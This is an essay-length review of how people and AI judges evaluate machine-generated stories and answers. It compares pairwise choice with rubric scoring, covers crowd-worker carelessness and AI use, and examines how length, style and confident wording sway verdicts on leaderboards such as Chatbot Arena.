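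The pattern was stronger when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge. In one version of the test, when it rated answers, the ratings-trained picks had a win rate of 47.7% and the choice-trained picks 42.0%. When it chose between answers, the rates were 43.9% and 47.3%. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo had also supplied the training data, so each scoring model had learned this judge's habits under one method. If the effect extends to other judges, a leaderboard based on choices would favor models that learned from choices, even if their answers were no better by other standards.

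### Asking which system writes better

In Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's story experiment, the same 90 crowd workers rated individual stories and estimated the chance that one system writes better than another, so differences between groups of readers can't explain the results. The stories came from people and from four sizes of GPT-3, named ada, babbage, curie and davinci from smallest to largest. The researchers expected readers to prefer each model's stories to those of the next smaller one, to prefer human stories to ada's, and to have no preference between human stories and davinci's.

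| Expected result | Average estimated chance that the first is better | First's average rating minus the second's |
|---|---|---|
| Babbage better than ada | 68.8% | +0.64 |
| Curie better than babbage | 63.0% | +0.32 (not significant) |
| Davinci better than curie | 57.5% | +0.24 (not significant) |
| Ada worse than people | 42.0% | −0.82 |
| People and davinci equal | 54.4% (not significant) | −0.39 |

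Asking about whole systems produced all five expected results. The ratings missed three, though two of those differences were in the expected direction but not statistically significant. If significance is ignored, both methods put the four sizes of GPT-3 in the same order.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that too little data doesn't explain the misses. They calculate that, with 90 workers and differences of the size they observed, both kinds of test had almost a 100% chance of reaching significance, even at a strict threshold. But two of the observed differences weren't significant even at a looser threshold, which is hard to reconcile with that calculation. The ratings may well have been a noisier measure, but this calculation doesn't show that they distorted the readers' preferences.

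The last row raises a different problem. The expected result was no preference, so a method could succeed there by failing to detect anything. The ratings favoured davinci's stories over human ones, which the researchers count as an error because an earlier study found that readers couldn't tell the two apart. But readers can enjoy one story more than another without being able to guess which one a machine wrote, and these workers may have enjoyed davinci's stories more.

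The assumption that larger models write better stories comes from reports that larger versions of GPT-3 write more coherent and creative text. It is plausible for those models, since coherence is a basic requirement and the smallest of them was not much larger than the older GPT-2. It is much less safe for current models, as *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found when it tested a similar assumption about models trained to reason at length. Seven students of English or psychology compared 60 pairs of stories, each with one story from a reasoning model and one from a model without that training. The reasoning models got 55.2% of the votes. GPT-5 beat the older GPT-4o with 60% or 63% of the votes, depending on its settings, but DeepSeek-R1 got only 42.9% against DeepSeek-V3. All of these results were compatible with no preference. A researcher who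 had treated the reasoning model's story as the right answer would have marked nearly half of the votes wrong.

It is also unclear why the system-level question had an advantage, because ordinary pairwise comparison was not tested. The advantage may come from weighing several stories by each system at once, or simply from comparing the systems directly. In a companion experiment with image generators, workers who had seen only one image from each system were surprisingly confident about which was better. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest that these workers failed to imagine how much a system's output can vary, and recommend showing at least four examples.

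### The missing repeat with stories and essays

The natural next experiment would have the same readers judge the same recent stories by pairwise comparison and by rubric, some weeks apart. Nobody appears to have published one in 2025 or 2026. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged the same Chinese paintings both ways, and agreement was closer for choices than for ratings (0.795 against 0.697 on a scale from 0 to 1). But a judge can take in a painting almost at once, unlike a story.

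Studies of stories have used both methods without connecting them. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three readers scored 100 texts from 1 to 5 on five qualities. The paper also had readers compare 30 pairs, one reader per pair, in a separate study, and analyses the two sets of results independently. In *Frankentext* (2025), which tests stories that a model stitches together from fragments of other texts, three people judged 30 stories singly and three compared 20 pairs. The single judgements included yes-or-no verdicts on relevance and coherence, while the comparisons covered qualities such as plot and creativity, so the two sets of results could not have been checked against each other.

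Comparing agreement figures from different studies does not fill the gap. The seven students who compared stories from reasoning models had an alpha of 0.07, while earlier readers' ratings of other stories on the same five qualities had a reliability of 0.60. As with the essay figures, the contrast is misleading because only the 0.60 describes pooled judgements. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* also notes that the earlier stories differed more in quality.

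The closest recent study of essays used only a rubric. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, three readers scored 24 machine-written and six student essays in Korean. The machine-written essays averaged 71.8 points out of 100, and the student essays averaged 53.4. Spelling and an appropriately formal style accounted for 44.7% of that lead, and the models would still have led by about 10 points without those two criteria. The students had the highest average for creative content, but the readers agreed poorly on that criterion. It is unknown whether the same readers would have picked the machine-written essays in a direct comparison.

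The study of reasoning models contains a small version of the missing test, because its readers chose a winner on each of five qualities as well as overall. Against DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 got 61.4% of the votes for provoking emotion, 58.6% for narrative complexity, 52.9% for empathy, 47.9% for authenticity and 39.3% for engagement. Weighting these equally, as many rubrics do, gives R1 a narrow lead with an average of 52.0%. But when the same readers chose the better story overall, R1 lost with 42.9%. With 20 pairs of stories, the difference could be due to chance, but it would also arise if readers gave engagement more weight than the other qualities.

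## How crowd workers judge generated stories

Crowd workers judged the chatbot answers and GPT-3 stories in those experiments, so some of the disagreement may come from careless reading rather than the method. Karpinska and colleagues studied how such workers rate stories by repeatedly running almost the same task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for short online jobs.

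### The same stories on different days

The researchers took 200 prompts from a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to prompts. For each prompt, they used one story by a Reddit user and one by GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that they had trained further on stories from the forum. They cut every story to 150 words or fewer. Three workers rated each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability, so each average below is based on about 600 ratings. No worker could take part in more than one experiment. The researchers expected the human stories to score higher because GPT-2 often lost track of the prompt within a few sentences.

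| Who rated, and how | Writer | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, one story at a time, day 1 | People | 4.00 | 4.11 | 3.71 | 3.37 |
| Workers, one story at a time, day 2 | People | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.71 | 3.73 |
| Workers, one story at a time, day 3 | People | 3.98 | 4.05 | 3.46 | 3.42 |
| Workers, one story at a time | GPT-2 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
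| Workers, both stories together | People | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Workers, both stories together | GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | People | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | GPT-2 | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

The first three rows show ratings of the same stories on the same task, with new workers each day. The human stories scored significantly higher than GPT-2's for coherence and relevance on day 1, for relevance and likability on day 2, and for coherence alone on day 3. Karpinska and colleagues conclude that workers can't reliably tell the two kinds apart. That is a little strong, since the human stories scored significantly higher on at least one measure every day. But a researcher who ran the study only on day 2 would have reported that people like human stories more, and one who ran it only on day 1 would have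 reported no significant difference in likability.

Agreement was also poor. Alpha for the human stories ranged from 0.11 to 0.27 on day 1 and from −0.04 to 0.02 on day 2. The workers in the table were experienced, with at least 1,000 approved tasks each, and all came from English-speaking countries.

Part of the shift between days probably comes from differences in which workers took part. Most workers rated only one or two stories, while a very small number rated more than half of them. If a few of those frequent raters are lenient, the day's average goes up. The significance tests also treated every rating as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. Comparing scores from different groups of workers can be misleading. In an extra run, workers from outside the main English-speaking countries gave the human stories 3.45 for coherence, well below the 3.82 that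 other workers had given GPT-2's stories.

### Thirteen seconds a story

The task times that Mechanical Turk reports are unreliable because workers can accept many tasks at once and then complete them one by one. Karpinska and colleagues instead measured the time between one submission and the next. One worker averaged six minutes per story according to Mechanical Turk, but the median time between that worker's submissions was 13 seconds. The teachers averaged 70 seconds on a human-written story.

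Paying by the story encouraged workers to rate quickly. At 20 cents a story, a worker who spends 13 seconds on each earns about $55 an hour, compared with about $10 for one who takes as long as the teachers.

Workers whose median time was under 40 seconds gave 42% of the ratings on average, with a range of 20% to 72% across experiments. Removing their ratings from day 2 raised the average for coherence from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38. The averages for relevance and likability barely changed, but they were already near the teachers'. Hurried reading may therefore explain much of the gap between workers and teachers on the coherence of human stories, though this is only one day's data.

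Even after the researchers raised the entry requirements to a 99% approval rate and 10,000 approved tasks, they would have had to discard 35% of the ratings. People who post tasks rarely reject work, so almost all workers, including careless ones, have high approval rates.

### Putting the two stories side by side

The clearest improvement came when workers saw the human story and GPT-2's story for the same prompt together and rated both. The human story then led by 0.44 for coherence, 0.79 for relevance and 0.49 for likability, which is about two-thirds of the gaps in the teachers' ratings. Neither group found a real difference in grammar, since GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences.

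Most of the change came from lower scores for GPT-2, whose relevance score fell from 3.44 to 2.70. Scores for the human-written stories stayed within the range of the earlier days for relevance and likability, and fell slightly for coherence.

A worker who sees a single story has to decide how coherent a story ought to be before scoring it. Someone who has just read three muddled stories may give the fourth a 4 because it is slightly less muddled. When the human-written version is on the same screen, the worker can use it as a standard, and in effect makes a pairwise comparison and records it as two scores. A severe worker marks both stories down, so severity cancels out when the scores are compared, as it does in ordinary pairwise comparison.

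However, the experiment changed two things at once. In the earlier runs, different people had rated the human and machine stories, but now the same person rated both and could compare them directly. Some of the improvement may come from using the same judges rather than from the comparison. The teachers rated the two sets a week apart and still separated them clearly, which suggests that using the same judges matters.

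Agreement between workers stayed as low as before, with alpha between −0.04 and 0.20. Karpinska and colleagues calculated alpha separately for the human stories and for GPT-2's, so it didn't count agreement that the human story was better. Workers could agree on that and still differ over whether the human story deserved a 3 or a 5. The scores also depend partly on which stories are shown together. GPT-2 got 2.70 for relevance next to these human stories, and might have got more next to worse ones.

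### English teachers agree on the winner and little else

The three teachers had advantages besides their training. Each rated all 200 human stories and, a week later, all 200 of GPT-2's, without knowing that a machine had written any of them. They said it took them 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, which most crowd workers never had the chance to do. They also spent longer on each of GPT-2's stories, 87 seconds instead of 70, trying to work out what the author could have meant. No crowd worker rated all 400 stories, so the experiment can't show how much of the teachers' clearer verdict came from expertise and how much from practice.

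Two more groups of teachers also preferred human-written stories to generated ones. Karpinska and colleagues hired three more certified teachers through a freelance website, who preferred the human stories on everything except grammar. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, hired another three and generated new stories with GPT-2. These teachers gave the human stories 4.29 for coherence and the generated stories 3.19. The human stories also scored higher for relevance (3.35 to 2.38), likability (3.78 to 2.59) and, by a smaller margin, grammar (3.76 to 3.56).

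Teachers hardly agree with one another about individual stories. In Karpinska and colleagues' study, their alpha for human stories ranged from −0.01 to 0.25, about the same as the crowd workers' on day 1. Their alpha for the relevance of GPT-2's stories was 0.54, but Chiang and Lee's teachers had an alpha of −0.03 on the same criterion. One of Chiang and Lee's teachers explained that she didn't count punctuation errors as grammar errors, so such differences may arise because careful raters interpret a criterion differently.

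Low agreement, then, is weak evidence that judges aren't paying attention. But it does mean that three ratings give little information about whether one story is better than another, even if hundreds of ratings can show which writer is better. Chiang and Lee encountered this problem when they used their teachers' ratings as the standard for testing AI judges. One of those judges, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, rated human stories higher, as the teachers did, but its scores for individual stories had a Kendall's tau of only 0.12 to 0.43 with the teachers' averages.

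Expert ratings weren't much more expensive. Rating 200 stories cost $144 with crowd workers, $187.50 with the first group of teachers and $262.50 with the freelancers.

### Readers who needed the text

Storium is a website where people take turns writing long stories together. Akoury, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *STORIUM*, added a button that let these writers ask a version of GPT-2 for the next few sentences. The writers could edit the suggestion before publishing it, and then rated it from 1 to 5. The researchers also had three crowd workers rate each of 100 passages from the model. In the first run the workers saw the background the model had received, and in the second they saw only the passage. The researchers measured agreement among the workers with a version of kappa for more than two judges.

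| | Storium authors | Workers with background | Workers without background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 3.96 | 3.59 (0.17) | 4.01 (0.46) |
| Coherence | 3.41 | 3.50 (0.10) | 3.63 (0.27) |
| Likability | 3.32 | 3.27 (0.07) | 3.28 (0.12) |
| Relevance | 2.55 | 3.32 (0.09) | not asked |

The authors and the workers differ most over relevance, which nobody can judge without reading the preceding text. The median time between submissions showed that most workers hadn't read it, although the website recorded an average of ten minutes per task. When the authors removed that text, the workers' agreement on fluency rose from 0.17 to 0.46, and their average fluency rating came within 0.05 of the authors'. The workers could therefore judge fluency well enough when the task was short enough to do properly.

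Akoury and colleagues also tested a second version of the model, which differed only in how it picked each next word. The story authors rated it much less coherent than the first (2.96 against 3.41). The gap was smaller among workers without the background (3.38 against 3.63) and almost disappeared among workers with it (3.44 against 3.50). Careless judging by the workers obscured a difference that the story authors, who had a reason to care, had noticed.

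The authors' edits also give some evidence that their ratings were sincere. They deleted most of what the model wrote, keeping around 16% of the text from the better version, and they kept more of the passages they rated as relevant (a correlation of 0.51). But an author judges whether a passage suits the story they have in mind, so an outside reader could reasonably find a passage relevant when the author did not.

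### What screening removes

Researchers can test workers before hiring them. Zhang, Mille and colleagues did this in *A Needle in a Haystack* (2022) for a related job, judging summaries of articles. They trained 200 experienced Mechanical Turk workers on six criteria, such as coherence and whether a summary captured the most important information. The workers then judged three summaries, the last with a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers. About an hour of further rating followed. Twelve workers passed, at a cost of about $43 per qualified worker.

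On a later task, eight of the twelve screened workers reached an alpha of 0.53, compared with 0.08 for unscreened workers. Removing the unscreened workers who had worked too quickly, or who had done only one or two tasks, made almost no difference. Taking enough time doesn't seem to guarantee a useful judgement.

In the first test, 62 workers failed to follow the highlighted instruction, probably because they hadn't been reading. Excluding them raised the average alpha on that test from 0.25 to 0.41. Zhang and colleagues then dropped 112 of the remaining 138 for giving more than one answer that differed from the researchers' own. Some of those answers were surely mistakes. But whether a summary is coherent, or which information matters most, is partly a matter of opinion, so this rule also excluded any worker who had thought about the questions and disagreed more than once.

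High agreement after such a test is therefore partly a product of the test itself. The test didn't clearly make the workers more accurate by outside standards, since their scores had a correlation of 0.03 with experts' scores on a sample of 50 questions. The margin of error ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be well below or well above zero.

*The Next Chapter* (2023), a study of storytelling by language models, reports that the same trial task for crowd workers gave quite different results at different times of day. Its researchers invited back only the workers who had done well, and included two control stories in each later batch to check that they were still reading.

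### Workers who ask a model

Careless workers can now use AI to answer, which is easier than clicking at random. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. More than half of these 100 had used such studies to evaluate model output, and 44 had noticed answers that workers had apparently written with AI. Among the most experienced researchers, the share who had noticed was 60%, which suggests that others had missed such answers.

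How often crowd workers use AI to answer depends heavily on the website. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic research, in the summer of 2025. They flagged people who copied questions out and pasted text in, who pasted something for every written answer, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of people on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people in each group. They couldn't confirm individual cases, and some people who admitted using AI may have been clicking at random, but the gap is far too large to be chance.

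The old remedy of removing the fastest workers doesn't catch those who use AI. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use, 28 had treated unusually fast completion as a sign of it. But Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, against six for everyone else. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but there was no evidence that they were faster. Only 67% of them answered a simple comprehension question correctly, against 91% of the others, even though the leading models answered it easily. Perhaps they used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest without reading.

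AI use would be harder to police in story ratings than in this survey, because a rating is a single click, with no pasted text to detect or style to recognise. When copy and paste was blocked on Mechanical Turk, 29% of people gave useless or unrelated answers. On Prolific, AI use fell from 8% to zero after people were asked not to use it, but with 50 people per group, that could be luck.

Asking a model for advice is also a problem, even when workers make the final decision themselves. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 crowd workers labelled texts on subjective questions, some of them with a model's suggestions on screen. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but they moved the labels towards the model's. Models then scored much better when tested against those labels.

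In 2021, the warning sign for agreement between judges was an alpha near zero. If several workers now consult the same model, alpha may rise, and a researcher could mistake that for better judging. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes scoring workers by the information their answers add beyond what a model would supply. The method detected low-effort cheating in real labelling data, but it can't yet reliably distinguish harmful copying from sensible use of AI.

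### Careful readers who reach other conclusions

Some disagreement remains even when people are plainly paying attention. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers whether a person or a machine had written each of five texts, and why. The researchers rejected 18.6% of participants across the whole study, mostly for explanations that were copied, vague or didn't fit the answer. The remaining participants, who had given usable reasons, judged stories correctly 62% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 48% when it was GPT-3, which is no better than chance. Alpha, which measures agreement between raters, was 0.03 for the GPT-3 stories.

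Crowd workers often gave contradictory reasons for judging a text to be human or machine-written. Some took spelling and grammar mistakes as a sign of a machine because they thought AI wrote badly, while others took them as a sign of a person. Workers also cited formal language and clarity as evidence for both answers. They could notice the same feature and still disagree because they had different beliefs about what machines can do. Showing them three practice texts with explanations raised their accuracy at identifying who wrote the stories to only 57%.

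Experience seems to help more than a short lesson. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found that a majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about whether a machine wrote the text for only 1 of 300 non-fiction articles. The result doesn't show whether such readers are also better at judging quality, because recognizing machine-written text is a different skill from deciding whether a story is good.

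*Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) compares expert and non-expert ratings of stories by people and models. For the study, 60 people and 60 models wrote stories of about five sentences around three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience rated the stories as experts, and 96 people from Prolific rated them as non-experts, with five ratings per story. For creativity, the experts gave the human stories an average of 3.58 and the models' stories 2.33. The non-experts nearly reversed these scores, giving the human stories 2.45 and the models' stories 3.65.

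The non-experts clearly favoured the AI stories, rating them as more creative even though they described them as wordy and full of pointless adjectives. Random clicking can't explain this preference, because it would pull both averages towards the same value. They also weren't confused about who wrote the stories, since they identified the author correctly 81% of the time.

Secret use of AI is a more plausible explanation for the non-experts' preference, because the three AI judges in the study also preferred the models' stories, and more strongly (4.26, against 2.41 for the human stories). But it would have to be very common to explain the result. If 8% of the non-experts had submitted a model's scores and the rest had judged like the experts, the human stories would still have scored about a point higher.

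The two groups also seem to have valued different things. The experts' scores rose most with how much a story differed in meaning from the other stories written from the same three words. The non-experts' scores fell with that difference and rose with the number of different words in the story. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) reports a similar group of mostly lay readers, who cared about rich vocabulary and readable sentences. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), general readers also preferred a prompted model's literary excerpts on quality, while readers with creative writing training preferred the human ones.

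Expertise may not fully explain Ismayilzada and colleagues' result. Each expert read all 431 stories, while a non-expert rated about 14. The models often repeated themselves, and the phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in their stories. A reader seeing it for the first time has no reason to find it stale. The experts also recognised the AI stories 94% of the time, so dislike of machine writing could have lowered their scores. And a hurried reader might reward longer, wordier stories because they look like more work, an error that would consistently favour those stories.

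If the non-experts' preference is genuine, recruiting more of them would only make the finding more certain. Screening them for agreement with the experts, as Zhang and colleagues did with summaries, would make the two groups agree more, but only by excluding the people who disagreed.

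## How length, style and confidence sway each method

A hurried reader can reward a story for looking like more work under either method, but the mistake arises differently in each. Suppose someone adds two paragraphs of ornate description to Story B, the orderly one about the ten dentists. A reader who sees both versions together will notice the new paragraphs and choose based on them, because nothing else differs. A reader who scores one version alone may never think about its length, and could easily give either version the same total.

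Length and style can still affect rubric scores through the halo effect. If ornate prose makes a reader think the writer is skilled, the reader may also score the text higher for coherence and originality. Length can also raise checklist scores, because a longer text has more chances to contain something that earns a point. Longer texts don't always score higher, though. Almost all the higher-level legal answers that Yang and colleagues tested were longer than the ones below them, yet they got the higher rubric total only slightly more often than chance.

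### How confident wording hides errors

The most detailed evidence about people comes from an experiment on the models of 2023. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, most of them machine-written. One group of crowd workers checked each text for ten kinds of error:

- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
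- acting like a person, or offering to do things a chatbot can't
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring instructions about format or length
- irrelevance
- factual errors
- misrepresenting information in the request
- self-contradiction

A second group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Workers saw two texts at a time but judged each one separately, and neither group chose a winner. The error list therefore worked like an atomic rubric, and the overall scores were bare ratings made side by side.

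Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each error lowered the overall score. Six of the ten had an effect. Refusing to answer cost a text the most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request cost it much less. (The other four errors were the rarest, each appearing in under 1% of texts, so the experiment couldn't show whether people mind them.)

Perhaps the scorers didn't care much about factual errors, or perhaps they didn't notice them. Anyone can see that a chatbot has refused to answer, but checking a fact means looking it up. A second experiment suggests that many errors went unnoticed. The researchers gave five models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively, or gave them no instruction about tone. Crowd workers again marked the errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 texts themselves to estimate the true error rates. These are the results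 for factual errors, leaving out refusals:

| Instruction to the model | Texts with an error, according to crowd workers | Texts with an error, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers found the most errors in the cautious texts and the fewest in the assertive ones, which is the opposite of what the researchers found. The researchers' figures come from only about 50 to 60 texts per row, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be chance. The researchers also concede that their own marking wasn't strictly unbiased. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% in the last row is much too large to be chance. Cautious texts may really have contained fewer errors, because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims.

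Complex language had less effect on how many factual errors the workers marked (4.4%, against 5.1% for simple language), but it seemed to hide repetition, which the workers marked in 3.2% of the complex texts and the researchers in 15.2%.

These were yes-or-no judgements about named faults, so using narrow criteria didn't protect the workers from the effect of tone. In another part of the study, the researchers sometimes slipped in a text that answered a different request. Workers correctly marked these texts as irrelevant, but they also judged them less factual and more self-contradictory than they otherwise would have, despite instructions to judge each fault separately. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers formed a first impression and let it influence how they judged individual errors.

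Workers who had just completed the error list gave overall scores that were more closely related to the errors than the scores from workers who had never seen the list. A rubric can therefore make judges take factual errors more seriously, but only if they notice them.

Assertive texts also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation alone doesn't show that tone raised the scores, because being good may itself make an answer sound more assertive. Scores also rose with length, until the texts became long enough for repetition to be a problem.

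### Length and formatting in public votes

Chatbot Arena's voters really do choose between two answers, and there are enough votes to estimate what style contributes. In 2024, the site's operators wanted to know why a small model, GPT-4o-mini, ranked so high and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes their solution, which was to add style to the Bradley-Terry model. In its simplest version, with length as the only style feature, the formula becomes

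log-odds that A beats B = u_A − u_B + c × z,

where u_A and u_B are the models' scores, z is how much longer A's answer is, and c is the effect of length on votes. The computer estimates c along with the scores. To calculate z, it divides the difference in length by the combined length and then rescales the result. Twenty extra tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore count for a lot when one answer has 20 and the other 40, but for very little when they have 500 and 520.

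The full version also counts headings, lists and bold text. Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold. If the rescaling is in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gains about 43 Elo points, which would raise its chance of winning an otherwise even contest to 56%. When the researchers left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists, which makes the two effects hard to separate using votes.

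With the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top two models kept their places.

The operators later added tone as a feature. According to LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, very positive answers did slightly better than their other features predicted (0.029) and negative ones slightly worse (−0.043). The number of emojis made almost no difference. Length still had the largest effect (0.238).

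Other leaderboards make similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a voting system that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) adjusts the verdicts of an AI judge that compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. It fits a statistical model to those verdicts, then predicts what they would have been if both answers were the same length. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's main ranking didn't correct for length at the time, so the closer match suggests the AI judge had favoured long answers even more than human voters did.

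An adjustment that suits one kind of question may not suit another. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that style affected votes differently when models were searching the web, so in August 2025 the operators made the unadjusted ranking the default for search. In May 2026 they began correcting for two more biases, which they had found in votes from ordinary chats that the site turned into comparisons. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies.

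In these votes, length and style are correlated with winning comparisons. Nobody scored the same answers one at a time, so the votes can't show whether scoring would have reduced the effect.

### AI judges that compare and AI judges that score

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on 319 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer followed the instructions and the other looked better but did not follow them. One instruction asked for an example that illustrated artificial intelligence. The good answer described a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. The misleading one listed nine applications, including self-driving cars and fraud detection, without developing any of them. When GPT-3.5-Turbo compared the two, it picked the list because it covered more.

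Each AI judge either compared the two answers or scored them separately from 1 to 5, in which case the higher score won. The researchers repeated the test on ordinary pairs of chatbot answers from a collection called MT-Bench. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human verdict:

| AI judge | Misleading pairs, comparing | Misleading pairs, scoring | Ordinary pairs, comparing | Ordinary pairs, scoring |
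|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36% | 52% | 61% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 78% | 67% | 62% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 83% | 68% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 88% | 69% | 52% |

Scoring worked better on the misleading pairs, and comparing worked better on the ordinary ones. Ties may partly explain scoring's poor results on ordinary pairs, since two answers with the same score count as a tie even when people preferred one. But comparing also did better on a third set of 358 pairs where ties weren't an option (94% to 90% for GPT-4o).

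GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than chance when it compared the misleading pairs, so something was drawing it towards the wrong answer. The judge had to explain its reasoning before each verdict, and in a sample of 100 explanations that ended in the wrong choice, 64 correctly described the bad answer's weaknesses. Having the judge assess each answer in isolation before choosing raised its accuracy on these pairs from 36% to 54%, which supports the idea that seeing the answers side by side was part of the problem. The same change hardly helped GPT-4o, which already did well on them.

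Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, changed the style of the texts themselves. They had GPT-4 answer 400 questions with format rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, because a program can check whether an answer obeys them. They then made versions that were more assertive, wordier or more flattering but still obeyed every rule. Four open models, two small and two large, had to judge only how well the answers followed the format. All the answers followed it equally well, so the right verdict was always a tie.

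When the judges scored answers separately from 1 to 7, they gave both versions the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. When they compared the two versions directly, they answered "tie" in only 2% to 7% of cases, although that option was available. They tended to pick the restyled version, even though they were explicitly told to ignore length.

The second test used ordinary MT-Bench answers. The researchers recorded which answer in each pair a judge preferred, had another model restyle the losing answer without changing its facts, and asked the judge again. The restyled answer won about 35% of the time when the judge compared the answers directly, but only 9% when it scored them separately. In a further test, the researchers made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. Those models climbed much further in a ranking based on comparisons than in one based on scores.

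The gap between 35% and 9% probably exaggerates how much better scoring is. Judges using a 7-point scale often give two answers the same score, and a judge that misses small differences in style may also miss small differences in quality. Jeong and colleagues saw this drawback on ordinary pairs, where the judges that were harder to mislead when scoring also agreed less often with people. Tripathi and colleagues did find that scoring still separated answers that broke the format rules from answers that followed them, even after the bad answers became more assertive, but a broken format rule is fairly easy to spot.

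It is also unclear how many of the reversals came from the particular styles. Assertive, wordy and flattering rewrites changed almost the same share of verdicts (35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9%), and the study had no neutral rewrite for comparison. The model that did the rewriting was newer than the ones that wrote the answers, so it may have made the answers clearer in general, which would justify some of the reversals.

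### Do people fall into the same trap?

Both studies tested AI judges, most of them now old or small. On misleading pairs, the disadvantage of pairwise comparison shrank from 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 2 for GPT-4o, so it may be smaller still for current judges. The results don't show how human judges would behave.

Jeong and colleagues expect people to behave similarly. They give the example of an interviewer who chooses between two candidates for an engineering job and picks the more fluent speaker over the one with stronger technical skills. They also cite psychological research from the 1970s in which people simplified complex decisions by relying on limited information. But that research is about overloaded judges, and scoring a long text on many criteria can also overload a judge.

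The direct evidence from people is mixed. When Yang and colleagues had the lawyers compare answers, length explained roughly two-thirds of their preference for "excellent" ones, but the lawyers never scored the lengthened versions. Bansal and colleagues collected both comparisons and scores from crowd workers and found no preference for length in either. The chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and answers rated 7 were no longer than answers rated 3 (about 48 words against 50). But these answers were all short and came from one small model, so the workers had little chance to be swayed by length.

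The option of a tie may also matter, because a judge who can say that two texts are equally good doesn't have to let style decide. The lawyers didn't have that option. The workers' combined verdict was "equal" for 31% of Bansal and colleagues' pairs, whereas the AI judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested hardly ever called a tie, even between answers designed to be equally good. But GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices in Bansal and colleagues' study came out as ties more often than the workers' did, so this isn't a general difference between people and AI judges.

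So comparing probably also makes people more sensitive to style when two texts are otherwise close, but nobody knows how large the effect is. Scoring doesn't reliably prevent style from swaying people either, since Hosking and colleagues' workers missed errors in confident texts while going through a checklist. A proper test would have people judge the same pairs by both methods, before and after a change in style alone.

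### When length is part of the quality

All these corrections raise the question of whether the judge was wrong to be swayed. Some influences, such as an answer's position on the screen or its loading time, have nothing to do with the text. Removing the effect of position loses no information about quality. Someone choosing a chatbot may still care about loading time. Length is much harder to classify because, as with the legal memos, the extra text may be useful.

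Suppose model X beats model Y in 60% of votes, a lead of 70 Elo points, and its answers are typically longer by one standard deviation. Adjusting for length with Chatbot Arena's coefficient would cut X's expected share to 54% and its lead to 27 points. This is fair if the extra text is padding, but it removes part of a real advantage if the extra text made X's answers more useful, and the votes are the same in both cases.

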